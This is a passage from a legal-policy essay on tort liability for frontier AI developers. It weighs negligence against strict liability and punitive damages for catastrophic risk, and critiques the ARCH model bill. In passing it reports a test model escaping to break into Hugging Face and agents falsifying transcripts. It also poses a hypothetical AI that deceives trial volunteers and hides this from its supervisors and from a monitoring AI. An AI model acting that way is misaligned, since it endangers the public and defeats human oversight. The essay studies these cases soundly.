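If precautions make each escape 100 times less likely, the yearly chance falls to about 1%. With ten such developers, the chance that at least one has an escape is still nearly 10% a year. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that a plaintiff would need to prove both how likely an escape is despite precautions and how much physical harm it could cause. A 1% chance of disabling a region's hospitals might be a highly significant risk of physical harm, but a 1% chance of a brief data breach is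 not.

OpenAI's hundredfold figure also has a limit, because the company could not restore every safeguard it removed without making the test less informative. It removed some of them because they hide what a model can do, and decisions about public release depend on knowing that. Monitoring and better isolation interfere much less with the measurement, so a court should give more weight to their absence.

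Weil's position would be best supported by a case in which a model escaped even though the developer had monitored the agents, checked the tasks, isolated the test and stopped it at the first alarm. The July incident was not such a case, and it caused no known physical harm. Section 20 would therefore not help Hugging Face recover the cost of its investigation, even if a court called the testing abnormally dangerous. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical injury and property damage, though he thinks they could extend it to data theft.

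The incident also bears on the problem of lost evidence in *Siegler*. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators could still reconstruct much of what happened, but they had access that an ordinary plaintiff might need months of litigation to obtain. If a future model erased the important records, a victim would have a much stronger argument for strict liability, or at least for making the developer prove it had been careful.

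### What developers say about their own models

Frontier developers now describe their models in terms that would have seemed exaggerated in a complaint a few years ago. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" and says that current capabilities could lead to loss of control. In September 2026 it classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Like OpenAI's reports on biological threats, these statements would help a plaintiff prove that the risk was foreseeable.

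They help the plaintiff less in showing that care cannot control the risk. A capability level describes what a model could do, and the developer will say that its safeguards prevent the model from doing it. OpenAI's warning about agents that find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems applies "absent sufficient safeguards", so it admits the danger but also claims that precautions work. The warning suits a negligence claim, because a company that knows its model is exceptionally dangerous has to take exceptional care. To support strict liability, the plaintiff would need evidence that the risk remains highly significant with the safeguards in place.

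The same statements can also help the defence. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, which supports the argument that such models are becoming common. A court should treat that prediction with some caution, because a dangerous practice does not become safer when more companies adopt it.

### What plaintiffs have argued so far

No American court is known to have ruled on whether frontier AI development is abnormally dangerous. Porcaro wrote in July that someone would eventually argue in court that it is. The University of Minnesota's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the suits over chatbot conversations rely on older theories, chiefly products liability, negligence and wrongful death.

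*Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) both include strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn, but neither includes a claim for abnormally dangerous activity. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) also includes claims for strict products liability, along with negligence and negligent entrustment, which means carelessly giving a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it.

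Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) lists strict liability among the ten counts, but that could equally mean liability for a defective product or for an abnormally dangerous activity.

These plaintiffs have good reasons to choose product law. Most of the claims concern people who used ChatGPT or people whom users harmed, and the abnormally dangerous activities doctrine is weakest for both groups. Product law offers them a recent favourable ruling in *Garcia* and, in California, a helpful burden of proof. The better test of Weil's theory would be a suit by someone with no connection to the technology, such as a hospital patient injured when an unreleased model escaped from a test and shut down the equipment keeping her alive.

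## Comparing what each rule leads developers to do

The hospital patient in that suit wants compensation. An economist would also ask how the prospect of being sued affected what the developer did before the accident. A developer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. But negligence and strict liability affect its decisions differently, and neither works well when the harm far exceeds what the company can pay.

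### How carefully and how often

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much they do it. Ramakrishnan illustrates the difference with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but few if any judges would let a jury call the detour negligent. If the driver had to pay for every injury he caused, he would take the long route only when the view was worth more to him than the added danger to others.

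A developer that tests unreleased models makes a similar choice. Suppose it takes every precaution a court would require, but each test still exposes outsiders to $55,000 of expected harm. The first test of the year is worth $200,000 to the developer, and each later one is worth $10,000 less. Under negligence it owes nothing for the remaining risk, so it runs 20 tests. Under strict liability it stops after 15, because the sixteenth is worth $50,000 and would add $55,000 in expected damages. The five tests it drops would have been worth $150,000 to the developer and caused $275,000 of expected harm.

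Weil uses this argument in a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, saying that a negligence court looks for a missing precaution and so cannot hold a developer liable when current science offers no way to predict or prevent what the model did. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless, as in the drug case *Lance v. Wyeth*. He also quotes Lord Reid in the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), who said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Jurors would also receive broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do, with no mention of activity levels.

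This is a good answer for a single important decision, such as whether to release a model, but it is less convincing for the sixteenth test. A plaintiff would have to persuade a jury that 15 careful tests were reasonable and 16 were not, and she would probably fail. The cricket club won its case too, because balls had rarely reached the road. Strict liability therefore still has an advantage where the danger comes from repeating a risky activity.

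### Benefits that the developer does not collect

That advantage depends on who benefits from the activity. If each test were also worth $100,000 to outsiders, perhaps because it revealed flaws in software that hospitals use, all 20 tests would be worth running. Under strict liability, the developer would still stop after 15, because it would pay for the harm to outsiders but receive nothing for the benefits to them.

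Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is especially serious for general-purpose models because they have so many uses. In one of his examples, a developer has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. The answers to a million such questions are worth $1 million in total, but the developer earns only $50,000 from them. A few users harm themselves with the information, at an expected cost of $200,000.

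Society gains $800,000 if the model answers, but a developer that is strictly liable for the self-harm loses $150,000, so it trains the model to refuse or give vague answers. Under negligence, the developer pays no damages if letting the model answer is reasonable. Strict liability could also affect which customers the developer serves. Ramakrishnan expects a public chatbot to attract more liability than an equally profitable service for businesses, because some members of the public have mental health problems.

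An old reply, given by an English judge in *Powell v. Fall* (1880) after sparks from a traction engine burned a haystack, is that a business that cannot pay for the damage it does should close. That makes sense when the engine's owner receives most of its benefit, but the developer cannot pay for the damage from the dosage answers, and the only reason is that it collects just 5% of their value. Ramakrishnan adds that liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market, and he cites research crediting a later liability shield with reviving vaccine production.

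Shavell and Weil give a more careful reply, which is to keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that helps outsiders. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. He argues that letting developers avoid paying for some of the harms they cause is a badly targeted subsidy by comparison.

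Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change what the model does. If the government gave the developer $1 million a year, the developer could keep the grant and would still be $150,000 better off refusing the dosage questions than answering them. To change the decision, the government would have to pay more than 15 cents per answer. It would also have to do this for every other useful but risky thing the model can do, which no agency could administer.

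This answer refutes the case for the general subsidy, but Weil has another argument. He expects liability to lead developers mostly to adopt safer methods, if those methods reduce the harm without losing much of the benefit. Suppose a $20,000 monitor could recognise users in distress and reduce the expected harm from $200,000 to $20,000. A strictly liable developer would install it, answer the questions and make a profit of $10,000.

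Once courts know about such a monitor, however, they would probably find a developer careless for leaving it out, so negligence would lead to the same result. Strict liability does better when nobody has invented the monitor yet, because it gives the developer a reason to fund the research.

### When the harm exceeds what the firm owns

The examples so far assume that the developer can pay full damages. Suppose a company worth $50 billion is about to deploy a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $40 million precaution would halve that chance, so society would benefit from a $500 million reduction in expected harm, from $1 billion to $500 million, for far less than that amount.

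The company's own figures are much smaller because it cannot lose more than it owns. Under strict liability, its expected loss is 1/1,000 of $50 billion, or $50 million. The precaution reduces this to $25 million. The company would save $25 million by spending $40 million, so it does not take the precaution.

If courts enforce negligence perfectly, and reasonable care requires the precaution, the company owes nothing once it takes that step. Spending $40 million now reduces its expected loss from $50 million to zero, so it complies.

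Call the company's assets *A*, the chance of disaster without the precaution *p*, and the chance with it *q*. The precaution saves the company

*A* × (*p* − *q*) under strict liability

*A* × *p* under perfectly enforced negligence

Negligence gives an insolvent company the larger reward for taking care because care ends all of its liability, including liability for the risk that remains. But the reward depends on courts detecting a failure to take care. If they would detect it only 60% of the time, the precaution saves the company $30 million, which is less than it costs, so the company again declines to take it. At this price, the company takes the precaution only if courts would detect more than 80% of lapses.

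They also have to recognise a careful company. Let *d* be the chance that a court finds a real lapse, and *e* the chance that it wrongly blames a company that took the precaution. The saving in millions of dollars is then

50*d* − 25*e*

With *d* at 90% and *e* at 20%, the saving is exactly $40 million, and the company has no financial reason to prefer either choice. If both are 100%, the company pays regardless of what it does, which amounts to strict liability. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let clear malfunctions reach a jury would probably raise both *d* and *e*. It would help most if developers could reliably prove that they had been careful.

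If the precaution costs $200 million, society would still gain $300 million overall. But the company would save at most $50 million, so neither rule would lead it to take the precaution.

| Rule | What the precaution saves the company | Does it spend $40 million? | Does it spend $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if the company could pay $1 trillion | $500 million | Yes | Yes |
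| Strict liability, with $50 billion in assets | $25 million | No | No |
| Negligence, if courts detect every lapse | $50 million | Yes | No |
| Negligence, if courts detect 60% of lapses | $30 million | No | No |

A richer company would be more careful. Under perfect negligence, it would need more than $200 billion in assets for the $200 million precaution to be worthwhile, and under strict liability it would need more than $400 billion. But a company may not be able to pay damages equal to its market value, because much of that value reflects expected future profits, which could disappear on the day of the disaster.

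Ramakrishnan gives a similar example, in which a developer with $5 billion could cause a catastrophe that does $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose from three safety programmes. A basic programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes.

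His figures support this for the advanced programme but not for the comprehensive one. If courts require the advanced programme, the developer will comply, because that costs $50 million, while stopping at the basic programme would cost $10 million plus an expected $50 million in damages. If courts require the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the developer does better to choose the basic programme and accept the $60 million total. Requiring the comprehensive programme may therefore produce less safety than requiring the advanced one. Ramakrishnan's claim would hold better if each safety improvement made juries more likely to find for the developer.

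Ramakrishnan also considers how each rule would likely affect decisions inside the company. Under negligence, its chief lawyer can argue for more tests because they may help the company defend itself in court. The lawyer could not make that argument under strict liability, and he fears that decisions would pass to businesspeople and programmers who worry less about such risks.

A developer that has already caused a huge loss may take further risks while it waits for judgment, because it expects to lose everything unless it earns enough to survive. Ramakrishnan worries that a frontier developer in financial trouble would respond by developing more powerful AI even faster. A negligence rule reduces this temptation somewhat, because the company may still win its case and a second accident would look bad to the jury.

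### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil wants courts to deal with insolvency by making developers pay for the risk of a larger harm before it happens. If a model causes harm that its developer can afford to compensate, and the way it failed suggests that the harm could have been far worse, courts would add punitive damages for that risk.

Suppose deploying a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but no company could pay if the catastrophe happened. There is also a 1% chance that the model will cause a smaller accident of a related kind. For the developer to expect to pay $100 million, the punitive damages in the smaller case must be

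$100 million ÷ 1% = $10 billion

The developer would then have a reason to spend up to $100 million to remove the risk. An award of this kind could also make the $200 million precaution in the earlier example worthwhile, since the company would again bear close to the full $1 billion risk.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and struggles to recruit participants honestly. It deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to compensation for her $100,000 loss.

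This version omits the division in the last calculation. If the developer had a 10% chance of causing such a trial scandal, a $2 billion award would cost it an expected $200 million, a tenth of the $2 billion risk it ran. To match that risk, the award would have to be $20 billion. Weil's earlier post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, states the aim more exactly: developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

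Weil suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that legislation could divert some of the money from plaintiffs to an AI safety fund. This would reduce the plaintiffs' windfall without reducing what the developer pays.

American law would not allow such awards today. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil expects that plaintiffs will be unable to prove either in most AI cases. The Constitution also limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a Utah man sued his insurer for refusing to settle claims against him after a road accident. The state courts approved $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court struck down the punitive award and said that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" to compensation would satisfy due process.

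In Weil's clinical trial, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is 200 to 1. If the $10 billion punitive award accompanied $10 million in compensation, the ratio would be 1,000 to 1. At nine to one, the punitive damages would be $90 million, less than 1% of what his method requires.

Courts have occasionally allowed more. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that the potential harm to be compared with punitive damages is harm to the plaintiff. It also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuries to people outside the suit, who would include most victims of the catastrophe Weil imagines.

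Weil says that state courts or legislation could reform punitive damages. Either could change the recklessness requirement, which is state law, but not a constitutional limit. A legislature might instead impose a public fine for creating catastrophic risk, but the fine would have to satisfy the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

The odds would also be very hard to estimate. If one expert put the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, the award would be $1 trillion on the first estimate and $100 million on the second. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil accepts that experts disagree deeply. He would ask the jury what risk the developer should have seen when it deployed that particular system, and he thinks the way the system failed would help answer that. He adds that errors would not matter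 much if juries were right on average.

Weil also points out that regulators need such estimates to decide which precautions are worth their cost, and must make them before any harm occurs. But a regulator can often manage with a rougher estimate than a jury can. A $40 million precaution that halves a risk is worth taking whenever the expected harm is above $80 million, whether the true figure is $100 million or $100 billion. A jury setting punitive damages has to choose a specific amount, and a large error could bankrupt a company or leave it paying almost nothing.

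Even with perfect estimates, the method works only if smaller accidents are likely enough. If the chance of the related accident were 0.1% instead of 1%, the award would have to be $100 billion, which the $50 billion company could not pay. If the catastrophe came without an earlier accident, there would be no lawsuit in which a court could award damages for the risk. Weil concedes that developers who are confident that no smaller accident would come first may take too much risk, though he sees no strong reason to expect such a pattern.

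A developer might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. It could, for example, train a model not to deceive trial volunteers without making it any more trustworthy in other work. In the AXRP interview, Weil proposes imposing the largest punitive damages for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. This is the right principle, but the jury would also have to estimate how much preventing the accident would reduce that risk.

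### What insurance can add

Insurance premiums could make a developer pay for risk before any accident happens. Weil wants legislatures to require cover that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy the model only if it found an insurer or raised enough capital to insure itself. This would especially help with overconfident companies, because the insurer would judge the danger independently.

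Cover on this scale may not exist. Weil told AXRP that current policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. In the earlier example, a $10 billion policy on top of the company's own $50 billion would put $60 billion at stake. Under strict liability, the $40 million precaution would then save only $30 million, less than it costs. To make the precaution worthwhile, the company would need more than $30 billion of cover, and its insurer would have to notice the precaution and reduce the premium for it.

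Weil would begin with a low estimate of what is insurable and let developers prove that they can buy more coverage. If a developer showed that it could buy a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would cover harms up to that amount, and only larger harms would count towards punitive damages.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also think compulsory insurance could help, but they have doubts. Insurers normally limit what they will pay, and some researchers think people overstate how well insurers monitor their customers. Insurers may also find the risk impossible to price because there is no past data on AI catastrophes.

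Recent changes in the insurance market support that caution. In 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI for use from January 2026. These exclusions apply to ordinary business policies, so if the ten-person dosage firm's insurer adopts one, the firm may have to buy separate cover for AI claims or operate without it. If the law required that cover and no insurer sold it, the firm could not legally operate.

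Governments have handled a similar shortage in nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each American nuclear site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and the operators' shared fund raises the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators are not liable beyond that total, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further loss.

This arrangement guarantees victims some compensation but weakens deterrence for the largest accidents. If a similar law limited the $50 billion company's liability to $16 billion, the precaution would save it at most $8 million under strict liability. Sharing the fund would give other developers a reason to watch the company, but under the cap the public would still bear most of a $1 trillion loss.

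Weil therefore rejects the model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the law can rely on rules for safety and on insurance mainly for compensation. Because nobody knows how to do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI system, he wants developers and their private insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. He presents this as a disagreement with van der Merwe and colleagues, but they mention the Act only as an example of a legislature replacing ordinary liability rules.

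Weil's position is consistent if the aim is deterrence. But a victim of a $1 trillion catastrophe gains little from unlimited liability when the company has only $50 billion, and might prefer a guaranteed fund. A legislature could require the fund without capping liability, though insurers and investors would probably ask for a cap in return.

### Reasons not to look for danger

Liability can also discourage developers from finding out what harm their models might cause. A test that reveals a danger may help the developer prevent it. But if the developer releases the model anyway and someone is hurt, the plaintiff can use the test to help prove that the model could cause such harm and that the developer knew. That knowledge can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan says this problem is familiar from litigation over toxic substances, where companies have had reason not to study their own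 products.

He finds it more worrying for AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies and some of the worst risks are still poorly understood. Makers of cars and chemicals also answer to regulators who can require tests and recalls, while developers of frontier models face much less regulation of this kind.

Strict liability removes part of a company's incentive to stay ignorant of dangers, since the plaintiff no longer needs to prove what the company should have known. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest it as a possible solution for certain risks. Ramakrishnan thinks it would help only partly, because evidence that the company knew of a danger would still increase damages for pain and suffering and could justify punitive damages.

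Strict liability could even make developers more willing to release models in ways that are hard to trace. A developer that offers a model through an API keeps records that may show who used it in a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights instead, the victim may never prove which model the attacker used. Under either rule, then, the developer is less likely to be held liable if it publishes the weights. But under negligence, Ramakrishnan argues, it also has to consider that a jury may find the riskier release careless. Strict liability removes that deterrent because it doesn't depend on whether the developer was careless.

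Another advantage of negligence suits is that plaintiffs' lawyers search for evidence of what the company did wrong. In other industries these searches have uncovered dangerous products and led to recalls. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which the threat to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it might have to pay. A plaintiff who did not need to prove carelessness would have less reason to search, though she might still do so in the hope of larger damages.

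The punitive damages Weil proposes could make developers more reluctant to record their risk estimates. A developer's private estimate that its model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe would be the plaintiff's best evidence for a $10 billion award, so the developer's lawyers would have a strong reason to keep it out of the files. Ignorance would not be a complete defence, though, because a jury could still ask what the developer should have believed.

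Developers still disclose some incidents despite the fear of lawsuits. OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in even though it contained evidence of OpenAI's own mistakes. But a company has other reasons to disclose an incident that outsiders already know about. The greater concern is that the fear of lawsuits will lead developers not to run some tests.

Legislatures could change these incentives. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document risks, and treating this work as evidence that they were careful. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against a developer that harms someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. Directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe if they had not hired independent evaluators. Their money would cover very little of the loss, but the threat would still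 matter to the people making the decisions, even if the company was certain to go bankrupt.

He doubts that any such change would be enough. An extra penalty for hiding an injury does not help much if nobody discovers the injury, and no penalty can take more than a company and its directors own. He therefore concludes that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance, with independent experts or officials checking that they do.

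### Whether regulation or liability should come first

In May 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law should mainly fill the gap until proper regulation arrives, and support it afterwards. If they could have only one, they would choose regulation. Besides the problems of insolvency and missing evidence, they worry about companies that misjudge their own models. The companies most confident that their models are safe will release them most eagerly, even when that confidence is irrational, and liability does little to deter a company that does not expect an accident.

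Tort law can also supplement regulation. Courts can consider new cases without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and an industry would find it harder to influence many courts than one regulator. The threat of a lawsuit can also lead companies to do more than the rules require.

Weil replied that August that liability should be the centrepiece. He sees the central problem with frontier AI as developers imposing risks on other people without paying for them. A carbon tax can solve this problem for climate change because governments can measure emissions, even though they cannot trace a particular flood to a particular power station. He expects the reverse with AI, where governments cannot easily measure how much risk a developer adds but victims can often trace an injury to a system and the company behind it.

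He also doubts that regulators know what to require. In the AXRP interview he says he wants the laboratories to have a reason to find out for themselves, or to wait six months for better tools. Regulation is good at enforcing established practices, but a company that follows all the rules has little reason to look for better ones.

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Frazier argued that it was too early to rely even on ordinary tort law while the norms for AI were still forming, and that different rules in each state would burden smaller developers. But a moratorium would also stop states from writing clearer rules, and people injured in the meantime would still need to know whether they could recover damages.

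The two main positions are closer than they look. Weil accepts that tort law cannot handle election interference, harms in countries that do not enforce American judgments, or the pressure that one company's open-weight release puts on its rivals to be less careful. He sees a role for direct regulation of some open releases and for government help against foreign hackers. His opponents accept that liability should continue once regulation is in place.

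Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the May article, has since moved further towards regulation. In September 2024 he wrote in a newspaper that detailed rules might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he said they were now emerging.

The $200 million precaution supports his change of view. Once experts know it works, a regulator can require it without waiting for a smaller accident or asking a jury to estimate the odds of a catastrophe. The regulator can also stop a deployment before the harm occurs, while a court can usually only divide up the company's remaining assets. Liability is more useful for precautions nobody has thought of yet, and for ordinary injuries that a developer can afford to pay for. Weil told AXRP that he could accept such safety rules, provided the statute expressly preserved the right to sue.

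## Writing the distinction into a statute

A legislature that wants a stricter rule for frontier developers than for application developers has to describe the difference in words a judge can apply years later, perhaps after a disaster. One short example is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for states that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published in July 2026. It would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, which no American court is known to have done. A frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model caused catastrophic harm, and existing tort law would still govern everything else.

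The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary of the bill, argues that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care, and that the risk stays high even with safeguards in place. Only the second argument is a reason to prefer strict liability to negligence, because negligence law already makes a company liable for failing to take reasonable care. The summary's best answer to this objection is that victims cannot prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence.

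### Who counts as a frontier developer

A company must meet two conditions. It must have carried out or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), and it must develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The bill defines a frontier model as one that can work in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing catastrophic harm. The bill puts the 10²⁶ figure in square brackets so that each state can choose its own.

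A common rule of thumb for the number of operations (C) is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. A model with a trillion weights that learns from 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the line. Two trillion more tokens would put it over. But many models use only a small part of their weights for each token, and N then counts only that part. If the same model used 40 billion weights at a time, its training would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 4% of the threshold.

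Compute is still an attractive test, because a company can calculate it before training starts and a court can check it afterwards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses the same figure. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, whereas the ARCH Act refers only to "a training run" and leaves open whether they count. SB 53 also imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while the ARCH Act has no revenue test. A revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is a weak measure of danger, and a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would fall below the threshold.

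Suppose a start-up trains a highly capable model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a terrorist uses it to kill 400 people. The start-up has never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it is not a frontier developer, and the victims' families have to prove that it was careless. If a larger company had trained an identical model after an earlier run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would be strictly liable. The compute test applies to the developer's history, not to the model that caused the harm. The Institute's summary wrongly describes the covered models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

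The result is even odder if the start-up trained its model on the answers of a frontier developer's model, a technique called distillation. The bill extends liability to the frontier developer whose model was distilled. That developer could therefore be strictly liable for the 400 deaths while the start-up was not, even if the distillation broke the developer's terms of use. Its main way to avoid liability would be an exception for contributions too remote for any reasonable jury to call a proximate cause.

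Governor Gavin Newsom made a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, the earlier California bill on the largest models, warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The objection gets stronger as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

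The bill's capability test does not solve this problem, because a company has to meet both tests. If meeting either test were enough, the bill would cover the start-up, but it could also make a small firm strictly liable for an ability it did not know its model had. The capability test also excludes almost nobody after a catastrophe, because the catastrophe itself is evidence of what the model can do. A state could instead let an agency test models and designate the dangerous ones, with strict liability starting on the date the agency notifies the developer. That would be fairer to small developers, but the agency would need access to models before anyone misused them.

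### Which harms trigger strict liability

The ARCH Act applies to harm that results in any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

Three cases show how these triggers work. In the first, a ten-person firm sells clinics a booking assistant built on a frontier model. The assistant loses a dialysis patient's appointment, and she ends up in hospital. In the second, a man uses a frontier model to plan an attack that kills 40 people and seriously injures 60. In the third, a similar attack kills 400. Neither attack damages infrastructure or destroys $1 billion of property.

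| Case | Does the ARCH Act apply? | What must the victims prove? |
|---|---|---|
| The booking assistant injures one patient | No. The harm is too small, and the firm would be exempt anyway | That the firm or the model's developer was careless, and that this caused the injury |
| The attack kills 40 people | No | That the developer was careless, and that this caused the deaths |
| The attack kills 400 people | Yes | That the model caused the deaths |

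The result in the first case is sensible, because negligence law deals reasonably well with a small firm's preventable mistake. The result in the second case is harder to defend. The families have to argue about the developer's testing, its monitoring and its duty to guard against crime, as the Florida shooting victims do now. If their state treats the model as a product, they can also try to prove a defect. The families in the third case don't have to argue or prove any of this, even though the developer may have behaved in exactly the same way.

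Even those plaintiffs could lose on causation if the attacker would probably have succeeded with another company's chatbot. The bill rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, but it does not mention the defence that a criminal's own act relieves the developer of liability. Courts have seldom imposed strict liability on sellers of dangerous things, so a drafter who wants strict liability for misuse should address that defence expressly.

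Under any numerical threshold, one more victim can greatly change what a developer owes. If the threshold is 100 deaths and each death leads to $5 million in damages, a careful developer owes nothing for 99 deaths, which cause $495 million in damages, but owes $500 million for 100. Lawyers would fight hard over whether to count a man who had a heart attack during the evacuation. SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in total, so the second attack would qualify. But SB 53 uses that definition to decide which risks a developer must plan for, and no damages depend on it.

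The 100 deaths can occur across several events, because the ARCH Act also counts the combined effect of all a developer's models over any 12 months. If other incidents involving the same developer's models killed 60 more people later that year, the families of the 40 could then rely on strict liability. They might not know which rule governed their claim until months after the attack.

The same clause could cover the suits over suicides. If the families of 100 people who died within a year could prove that one company's chatbots had caused all the deaths, the company would be strictly liable for each of them. A single family could hardly prove 99 other cases, but families in a class action or a coordinated proceeding might. A legislature may want that result, but if it means to cover only sudden disasters, it should count only deaths from a single event.

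### Whether the infrastructure trigger is too broad

The fourth trigger is a "significant" disruption of critical infrastructure, but the bill sets no minimum for how long the disruption lasts, how many people it affects or what it costs. The bill borrows the federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. It then adds anything whose disruption would have such an effect on the state.

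Suppose an AI agent's mistake shuts down a state's card-payment network for two hours. Nobody is hurt, but 200,000 businesses lose an average of $500 each. Negligence law normally does not compensate purely financial losses like these. Under the ARCH Act, the businesses could together claim $100 million without proving carelessness. However, the bill does not list the kinds of loss that victims can recover, so a court might read it as limited to physical harm.

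The penalties are also out of proportion. A state attorney general could seek up to $5 million for each violation, with no limit if the harm involves critical infrastructure. The payment failure could therefore lead to a larger fine than the attack that killed 400 people.

But deleting the trigger would go too far. If an escaped model shuts down a hospital patient's equipment and she dies, she may be the only person killed, so none of the other triggers would help her family. A narrower version could require either physical injury or the loss of an essential service to, say, 100,000 people for a full day. It could also exclude lost profits.

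The bill declares "development, training, and release" to be abnormally dangerous, so the developer in the hospital case could argue that the wording doesn't cover a model that escaped during a test and was never released. The next clause favours the patient's family, because it makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm from a frontier model. Replacing "and" with "or" would remove the ambiguity.

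### Who stays outside the Act

The ARCH Act exempts everyone except frontier developers that contributed to the model. The exemption covers businesses that deploy the model or build it into a product, resellers, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users. A company loses the exemption if it is an affiliate of the developer and shares its day-to-day management, so a frontier developer cannot avoid liability by releasing its models through a subsidiary.

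The exemption covers only liability under the Act. If the attacker in the third case had used a small firm's application, the families could still sue the firm for negligence. This is better than complete immunity because the firm still has a reason to monitor its product, but it does not have to pay for a catastrophe that it took reasonable care to avoid.

The exemption is too generous to a firm that removes a model's safeguards. A firm that has never trained a model above the compute threshold does not become a frontier developer by modifying someone else's. The original developer would be strictly liable for harm that its safeguards might have prevented, while victims would have to prove that the firm that removed them was negligent. A legislature could withhold the exemption from anyone who knowingly disables safeguards.

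A separate clause for open-weight releases makes a developer that publishes weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them, or from any model derived from them, for five years after the release. The general rule for other frontier models has no foreseeability condition or time limit. A developer could argue that publishing the weights gave it more protection than keeping them private, even though it can never take them back. The Institute presumably meant the clause to add to the general rule, and the bill should say so. The bill also never defines "high-capability AI model", the term it uses for the models this clause covers.

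The bill voids any contract that requires someone else to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act. In the third case, the developer could not shift its liability for 400 deaths to the firm whose application the attacker used. The ban does not apply to the first two cases, because any liability there comes from ordinary tort law. A standard contract could still require the small firm to cover the developer's losses from the 40 deaths, up to everything the firm owns.

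The ban may also be too broad. It covers any contract that requires a person other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" the developer, and an insurance policy is such a contract. Read literally, the clause would void the insurance that victims might need most. State laws against unfair indemnities in construction contracts often expressly exempt insurance, and a state that adopted the ARCH Act should do the same.

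### Whether compliance should be a defence

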